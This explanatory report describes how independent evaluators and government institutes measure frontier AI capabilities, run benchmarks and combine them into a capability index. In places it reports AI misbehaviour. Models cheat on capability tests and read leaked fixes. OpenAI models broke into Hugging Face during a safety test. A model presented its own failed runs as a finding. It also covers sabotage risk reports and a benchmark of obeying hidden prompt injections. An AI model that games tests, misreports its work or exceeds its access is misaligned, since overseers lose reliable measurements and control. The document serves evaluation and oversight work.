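# How Independent Organisations Track Frontier AI Capabilities and Inform Safety Disclosure Norms

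## The organisations that track frontier AI and the documents companies publish

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable at the time of its release. A small number of companies make such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and much of what the public knows about the models comes from those companies. Since the early 2020s, several outside organisations have also tested the models, estimated the resources that went into them and published the results. Such an organisation counts as an independent evaluator if it is not owned or run by the company that made the model. This modest standard still allows commissioned work, free use of models and other ties.

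### Why outsiders measure

AI companies test their own models, sometimes at length, but they also choose the tests and decide which results to publish. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected in a spring 2025 Transformer article, *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares models from seven companies and shows how unevenly the companies report. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, including a trial of whether the model helped people to acquire a bioweapon, and compared the scores with those of humans and other models. Google reported in moderate detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with multiple-choice tests, expert assessments and three public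 benchmarks. DeepSeek reported nothing for R1. These disclosures differ too much for readers to rank the three models by biological danger.

Companies also choose whether and when to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests. It had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. As Transformer notes, some people read that promise as setting no deadline, but for several weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document that normally comes with a new model and reports on its abilities and risks. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found the whole industry opaque about its training data, the computing power it spends on training, how people use the models and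 how that use affects society.

By May 2026 the US government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Such models can do harm before release, so a public that learns about them only at release would learn of the risks too late. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test and without human direction.

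### What there is to measure

Most of the work consists either of testing what a model can do or of estimating what went into making it.

The basic tool for testing and comparing models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks vary widely in form. Of the nine that make up the main index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one has 3,000 factual questions, and models earn credit both for right answers and for not inventing wrong ones. Another has 66 tasks that the model must carry out by typing commands into a computer, and automatic checks determine whether it passed.

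A model cannot type commands without a scaffold (many testers say "harness"), the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. In an office-work benchmark from Artificial Analysis, for example, the scaffold lets the model run code on a sealed-off computer with no internet connection and take up to 500 turns on each task. The same model may score differently in a different scaffold, so a score reflects both the model and the scaffold. The testing policy in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* therefore provides for two separate results on the foundation's newest benchmark, one with a minimal scaffold that is the same for every company's models and one with the memory features that the model's maker designed.

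The main input measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects compute figures, reports that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Eight billion people each doing one sum per second without stopping would need about two billion years to do that many. Newer models may well have used more, since most companies don't publish their compute figures. Compute matters to disclosure because some laws use a compute threshold, which means they cover models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

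### The main trackers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021, mainly builds databases. The largest lists the training compute, size and cost of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950. Others cover data centres, chips and AI companies. Epoch AI also gathers results from over 40 benchmarks and combines them into a capability index, which scores a model's general ability as a single number.

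METR is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long chains of actions on a computer, to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. METR also publishes risk assessments, which draw on evidence beyond test scores.

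The company Artificial Analysis ranks AI models. Its Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and the company also reports the cost of running each model through the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024, tests a narrower range of abilities. It writes puzzles and small games, keeps some of them secret, and tries to test people and models under the same procedure so that every model's score can be compared with a human score.

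Two organisations track how models behave as well as how capable they are. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs a dashboard with separate rankings for text, vision and risk. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced the dashboard with a risk ranking that averaged six tests, including one of how easily a user can push a model into deliberately giving false answers. The centre also measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can do, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes its newer CheatBench, which counts how often models take shortcuts to reach a goal. The company Gray Swan sells testing and protection to businesses and the leading AI labs, according to its own *Research-First AI Security*. In December 2026 it launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds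 Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported. One benchmark measures how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), working with researchers at other universities, examines companies rather than models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each based on whether a company discloses a particular piece of information. The Future of Life Institute also grades companies, but on their overall safety practices.

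### Government institutes

Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after their release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In autumn 2026 the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Despite the similar initials, neither organisation is connected to the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

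Both institutes meet the definition of an independent evaluator and see more than most private trackers do, but unlike those trackers, they work for governments. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute says it had evaluated over 30 models since November 2023 and had previously shared its results mainly within government and with the AI companies. The American centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for testing in classified settings.

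Politics can also change how much such a body publishes. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* describes a centre that has stopped releasing safety assessments and has no permanent director. That account is second-hand, and the centre still asked for public comment on draft guidance on 24 November 2026, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. ("Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do.) But guidance on how to test does not replace test results, and a government institute can keep testing for years without making its findings public.

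### Three levels of information

An evaluator's access to information limits what it can establish. The lowest level of access is to public information, such as company announcements, technical papers and system cards. This level also includes evidence that companies leave unintentionally, such as the building permits and satellite images Epoch AI uses to work out the size of data centres. Anyone can check findings based on public information against their sources, but where a company has published nothing, the evaluator can only estimate.

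The next level up is paid access to released models. An evaluator opens an account, sends its test questions to the company's servers through an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) and pays by the amount of text. Artificial Analysis and the ARC Prize Foundation do most of their testing this way. They get roughly the same access as any customer, with the company's safeguards switched on, and learn nothing directly about how the company trained the model or what it runs internally. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download the trained model and run it elsewhere.

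Privileged access covers what a company shows only to chosen outsiders: models before release, internal models, staff and records. According to NIST, developers often give the American centre versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that its testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would hide. METR's list of its own risk assessments has 22 entries, and 19 are labelled "Partnership" to show that a company was involved. These range from an early study of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 to an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR could test without permission because they are open-weight.

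Companies usually grant privileged access voluntarily, on terms that vary, and the access can be limited. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach a cap on use. System cards that report outside testing may therefore refer to very different amounts of work.

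### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

Three kinds of company document come up again and again in arguments about disclosure.

A system card, or model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report its capabilities, risks and safety tests. There is no standard length or content. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 Opus included about sixteen pages on chemical and biological risks alone.

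A safety framework is a published policy on which capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It usually covers many models. Google's framework, for example, uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis of twelve such policies, found that they have much in common: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of the model's weights against theft, limits on deployment, a schedule for testing, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. The policies also differ greatly. Most focus on catastrophic risk, while those of Nvidia and Cohere give more attention to risks in particular fields of use. A more detailed framework is not necessarily more binding. In the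 Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the reviewers credit five large developers with fuller frameworks than before, but find that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

The newest of these documents is the risk report, in which a company argues how much risk its models pose and sets out its evidence. A system card can leave readers to draw their own conclusion from a table of scores, but in a risk report the company has to state a conclusion and defend it, so outsiders can challenge the reasoning as well as the numbers. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in this way. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harm from a model that works covertly against the people in charge of it. It reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, and the part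 of a broader report that deals with AI systems automating AI research in May 2026.

### How tracking can matter to disclosure

Outside tracking can bear on what companies disclose in two ways. The simpler is by supplying facts the companies withhold. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute where a developer gives no figure, and the Center for AI Safety runs the same risk tests on every company's models, which no single company's system card can offer. However, outside estimates carry an error that the company could remove by publishing the figure, and testing a released model cannot reveal what the company saw in an unreleased one.

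Trackers can also supply the measures and formats that disclosure rules then adopt. METR says that it prototyped a way for developers to scale their safeguards according to measured capabilities, and that many have since adopted safety frameworks built on this idea. This is METR's own account of its influence, but the frameworks are public and have this structure. A more recent example is AVERI, an audit-focused organisation that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI began with a paper that defined four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. In July, the governor of Illinois signed a bill that AVERI had endorsed. From 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of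 them. The endorsement does not prove that AVERI's paper shaped the law, since legislators might have arrived at audits without it.

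## Running benchmarks independently

Running a benchmark involves a series of technical choices, and different evaluators may make each of them differently. Epoch AI went through these choices one by one in its newsletter, mostly using the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. This is about as simple as a benchmark for current models can be, yet Epoch AI got scores of about 80% and under 40% from the same model, depending on which company's servers ran it.

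### From question to score

Everyone who uses GPQA-Diamond asks the same questions, but each tester has to put them in a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Testers rarely use the code that came with the benchmark, and their own prompts differ. In one version, OpenAI tells the model to think step by step and finish with a line giving the letter of its answer. In another, it only tells the model to give the letter at the end. Some testers also add a system message, a general instruction that comes before the question.

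The tester also sets the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each next piece of text. At 0, the model nearly always chooses the most likely piece. Of four common testing programs that Epoch AI compared, one uses a temperature of 0 by default, two use 0.5 and one uses 1. For its own published results, Epoch AI uses the default in each company's API and leaves the system message empty.

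Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one setup varied by a similar amount. The range is therefore poor evidence that prompt wording matters much for a modern model on a simple test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless repeated it as an example of unreliable testing.

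The scaffold matters far more when the model has to act as well as answer. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests models on fixing 500 real software bugs. By changing only the scaffold, Epoch AI moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. Testers can compare models by giving them all the same simple scaffold. To find out the most a model can do, they need to run it inside the best commercial product, but the score then partly measures the product as well as the model.

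Such a test also needs a working computer environment for each task, and these can break. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 bugs because it could not get the other 23 tasks to run. If a model fixed 70% of the 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from about 67% to 71%.

GPQA-Diamond is easy to score because a short program can search the model's reply for the letter of its chosen answer. For a coding task, the tester runs the model's code against a set of checks. Other benchmarks need a second AI model, either to grade free-text answers or, in the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, to play the customer. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this second model can noticeably change the score.

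The largest differences in benchmark scores come from the provider, the company whose servers run the model. Providers that host the same open-weight model should all give the same results. The Decoder describes an Epoch AI chart of 15 providers running GLM-4.6, in which two scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond and two others scored below 40%. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived at once, and others returned empty answers or cut them off early. In one case, an intermediary failed to pass on the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, and the model scored the same at all three levels.

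In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its public results, by contrast, it clears nearly all errors before reporting a score. The 40-point gap therefore shows how wrong a careless test can go, but is weak evidence of how much carefully run tests disagree. These faults affected new models most, and those are the models whose scores people most want.

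The problem is milder for closed models, but a company may offer several interfaces to its servers, and scores can depend on which one an evaluator uses. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

Despite the room for error, Epoch AI reports in its newsletter that the GPQA-Diamond scores developers publish match those from its own repeated runs. On a simple test like this one, independent runs are useful mainly because one tester treats every company's model in the same way.

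### The error bar

A careful tester runs the benchmark several times, averages the results and publishes an error bar. Part of the error comes from the limited number of questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a model answers 70% of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the model's real ability on questions of this kind could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. The tester needs four times as many questions to halve the error. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for a model that scores 77%.

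According to Epoch AI, testers usually run GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times, though Epoch used only four runs in its provider experiment to save money. Repeated runs average out random variation in a model's answers. They don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, because asking 100 questions ten times still tests the model on only 100 questions. This uncertainty is somewhat smaller when two models are compared on the same questions, since a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Even so, a two-point lead on a benchmark of this size is weak evidence that one model is better.

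### Leaked questions

Error bars on a benchmark score don't account for the possibility that the model saw the answers in training. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include public benchmarks. OpenAI found that models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It concluded that all the models it examined had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. The models also did better on tasks they had seen, partly because some of the tests checked for details that the problem description left out. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

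Testers usually protect a benchmark by keeping its questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation reports top scores only on its semi-private and private task sets. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the questions to the company's servers, so those tasks can never be wholly secret. The private set avoids this because the foundation uses it for competition entries that run offline. Some testers accept a less reliable provider because of a similar worry. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own servers often have weaker data-security guarantees than those of other providers. Secrecy also depends on who paid for the questions. This became an issue with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money.

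Even secret questions become easier for AI systems over time. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, scored 91.25% in 2026, up from 24.03% the year before. Because the set is private, leaked answers are unlikely to explain the rise, which makes the progress more credible.

### Cheating during the test

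A model that has never seen the answers may still find them during a test. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained the full history of each software project, including changes made after the bug, and the model read the fix there. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information that the test's designers did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the real situation. NIST used an automated tool to search records of past tests for such cases and had people confirm each one, but it warns that the tool may have missed some.

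The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that cheats can seem to have an ability it lacks, which is a serious problem when the test is meant to show whether the model is dangerous.

Some trackers now measure cheating itself. The table gives December 2026 results from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, as reported by iAfrica and by Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

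| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates come from only 25 scenarios, so the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could easily change with a different set. The gap between 4% and 50% is too large to dismiss in this way. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own models appear in the tracker. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's open-weight models were among the models that cheated most often, so that result shows no sign of favouritism.

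Cheating rates also depend heavily on what the tester tempts the model to do. IT Brew reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test; its rate on Gray Swan's test was 4.1%. The next lowest rate on CheatBench was Muse Spark 1.3's 39%, so any OpenAI model in that ranking cheated at least that often. Gemini cheated 75% of the time and Grok 78%. Both tests place Anthropic's models among those that cheat least and xAI's and Google's among those that cheat most, and that pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

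### ARC-AGI-3

The choice of scaffold had its most public consequences on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions and require no specialist knowledge. The player has to experiment to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation set its human baseline. It tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. People could solve all of the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This excludes everyone who gave up, so the baseline is more demanding than a typical person's performance. ARC-AGI-3 measures how few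 actions a player needs as well as whether they finish, because a program that tries every possibility may win without understanding anything.

At launch, frontier models scored under 1%. Their scores then rose very quickly, but the size of the rise differs between the foundation's two setups. In the standard setup, which uses a minimal scaffold, the model can write notes and carry them through the game, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The other setup, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses the maker's own memory features. With these, the model keeps its earlier reasoning, which the testers cannot read, and condenses the older parts of a long game.

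| Model | Standard setup | With the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI itself ran the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, and the result started a dispute, which The Decoder covered. OpenAI pointed out that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technology around it. The foundation replied that it leaves out company-specific features to keep the comparison fair. They also disagreed over whether the foundation had used an older type of connection that lacked useful features. The foundation has published both kinds of result since GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026.

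A customer who uses GPT-6 Astra can have the memory features, so a test without them understates what that customer gets. The model was also cheaper to run with the features, costing about $19,000 for its best result compared with $26,000 without them. But only the standard setup rules out memory software as the cause of a difference between companies' models. It also reveals more variation. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, compared with 96.7% to 99.9% with the memory features.

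The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing its launch claims on the 99.9% score. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly the ability to learn anything a human can.) The headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, was fairer because it gave both results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports the newer model's scores, for which a fair headline would be "GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% with OpenAI's own memory features". The lower score also matters for the ranking, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A reader who saw only the 100% would wrongly conclude that OpenAI led in both setups.

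With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 reached saturation in about six months, meaning that the best models now score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. GPT-6 Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although the foundation had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. The foundation still does not regard the model as AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is seldom true of office work.

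### Grading real work

Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can score, but much paid work can't be scored that way. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety helped to create, uses 240 freelance projects that professionals have already completed for pay, in areas such as architecture, animation, graphic design and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI agent's work with the professional's, and the index gives the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

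In October 2025 the best agent in the index's original study completed 2.5% of the projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported the centre's own tests of newer models, in which Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The centre had also improved the scaffold, so not all of the rise was due to the models. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Because Anthropic sells the model, that figure deserves less confidence than the centre's own results until the centre reports the same score. The trend is steep even without it, since the best models had already reached around a fifth on the centre's index, according to IT Brew. Human judges also notice things that automatic checks would miss, such as the possibility, noted by the centre's researchers,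 that an agent might use an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model it had never built.

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In February 2026, one of its researchers gave AI agents three tasks that staff had done, and the agents failed all three. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test covering five kinds of work that staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The model has to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch AI grades the result against a list of requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

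In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. This does not mean they could do 65% of the work, because they may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch AI would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 made a chart too cluttered to read, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

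The November round tested six models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, even though the two are almost level on the index that Epoch AI computes from ordinary benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by humans. A test with one correct answer per question would probably not have revealed any of this.

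Hand grading is slow and depends on the grader's taste. People take hours to judge work that a program could score in seconds, so evaluators can run fewer tasks and fewer repeats, which widens the error bars. Experts also disagree. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* cites a 71% agreement rate among human experts who graded a set of professional tasks. In Epoch AI's test, a single organisation chose the tasks, set the standard and graded the work, so part of the 17-point gap could reflect a preference for one model's style.

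These are good reasons to distrust small differences between models in such tests, but weaker reasons to doubt the main finding, because a model that mistakes its own error for a discovery has failed by anyone's standard. Epoch AI also argues that safety researchers already rely on human judgement when they rate how dangerous a model is. Comparing results over time is a harder problem. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score may stay flat even as models take over more of the work.

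## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

A single benchmark is useful for comparing models only within a limited range of ability. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. None of these tests could have tracked progress over the whole period. Epoch AI, which published the scores, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

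Testers could avoid this problem by running every model on every benchmark, but few people pay to run new models on easy old tests or old models on tests they are bound to fail. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs. The paper, which Google DeepMind funded, offers a way to compare models despite the gaps. Epoch AI builds its own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in the same way. The code is public (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's version for internal use with its own benchmarks.

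### How the index works

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives each model one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two: its difficulty *D* and its slope *a*. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, and a model at 130 should score about 27%.

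The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, the coding test WeirdML and the first ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar capability well, but it soon saturates.

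A computer program estimates the difficulties and slopes together with the capabilities, which is possible because some models have scores on more than one benchmark. In this invented example, models A and B have scores on both benchmarks, while model C has a score only on the harder one.

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A (capability 150) | 73% | 27% |
| B (capability 130) | 27% | 5% |
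| C (capability unknown) | not tested | 50% |

A and B are 20 points apart, so the formula fits their scores on the harder benchmark only if that benchmark has a slope of about 0.1 and a difficulty of about 160. Model C scored 50% there, so its capability must also be about 160. This puts C 30 points above B, although the two were not both tested on the easier benchmark.

With real data, no single curve fits every score exactly. Ho and colleagues had to estimate 255 unknown numbers from 1,324 scores. Their program starts with the same values for every model and benchmark, then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. The estimates are least reliable where there is little overlap. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to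 zero on them, which makes it hard to tell where the curve begins to rise.

Benchmark scores alone do not determine the index's scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Epoch AI therefore has to choose two fixed points, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

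### How certain a score is

Epoch AI used to estimate the uncertainty of these scores by refitting the index hundreds of times on resampled data and measuring how much each model's score varied. It now uses a Bayesian model, which estimates how plausible different combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes are, given the benchmark scores. It made the change in November 2026, according to its page on Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index. The Bayesian model assumes that actual benchmark scores scatter around the predicted ones, more on some benchmarks than on others, and less near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's plausible values as its score, with a 90% range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The two anchor models have no range because every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

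These ranges are wide compared with the gaps between leading models. A September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI used data from before the change, in which Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9). This 0.8-point lead is weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 was the more capable model.

A score near the top of a benchmark gives a less precise estimate of a model's capability. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A model that scored 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would have a capability of 161.6, give or take 0.75, but a score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. Epoch AI used to require scores on four benchmarks before it rated a model. It now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model can't qualify on tests it has mastered or failed completely.

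### What the index has shown

The top score on the index has risen faster since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found in its September analysis that the score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. At the faster rate, the best models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about eleven months and on WeirdML in two and a half years, which fits the usual lifespan of a benchmark.

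Two lines drawn through the data will nearly always have different slopes, so Epoch AI needed a way to check that the change was real. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves that bend upwards. The researchers fitted each curve to only the earlier results and measured how well it predicted the following six months. They then added the next result and repeated the test.

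Of the four capability measures tested, separate lines predicted best for three: the index, METR's time horizon, and a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from answers to individual questions. A single straight line predicted best for the fourth, WeirdML. This may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines, so the data favour faster progress but don't establish its exact rate.

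Ho and colleagues generated artificial scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, then measured how long their method took to detect the change. With moderate noise, it took two to three months. However, the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of the artificial histories that contained none, so a detection justifies little more than further investigation.

On the real data, it placed a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This narrowly missed the paper's threshold for detecting an acceleration, which was a factor of two. The break also came five months before the first reasoning models, which makes them a less certain cause. Epoch AI notes that companies made other changes at about the same time, such as using more computing power to answer each question and doing more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.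 Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on those subjects, and Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have seen the same acceleration.

New models now also overtake the leader sooner. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The length of a lead can depend on a tiny difference in scores, though. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead by scoring 126.5 against 126.2, when the range for each model was more than six points wide. Successive leaders can also come from the same company. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026.

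With a common scale, researchers can also measure in months how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They do this by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and scored 152.0. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so the lag was about seven months. The lag would be about eight months if GLM-5.2's true score were at the bottom of its range, and about six months if it were at the top.

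The lag varies a good deal with the timing of releases. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, only about five weeks after o1, the first closed model to reach its level. Epoch AI calculates a separate index for cybersecurity, where it put the lag of the best open-weight model at six to seven months in October 2026. The real gaps may be larger, because there is some evidence, according to Epoch AI, that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

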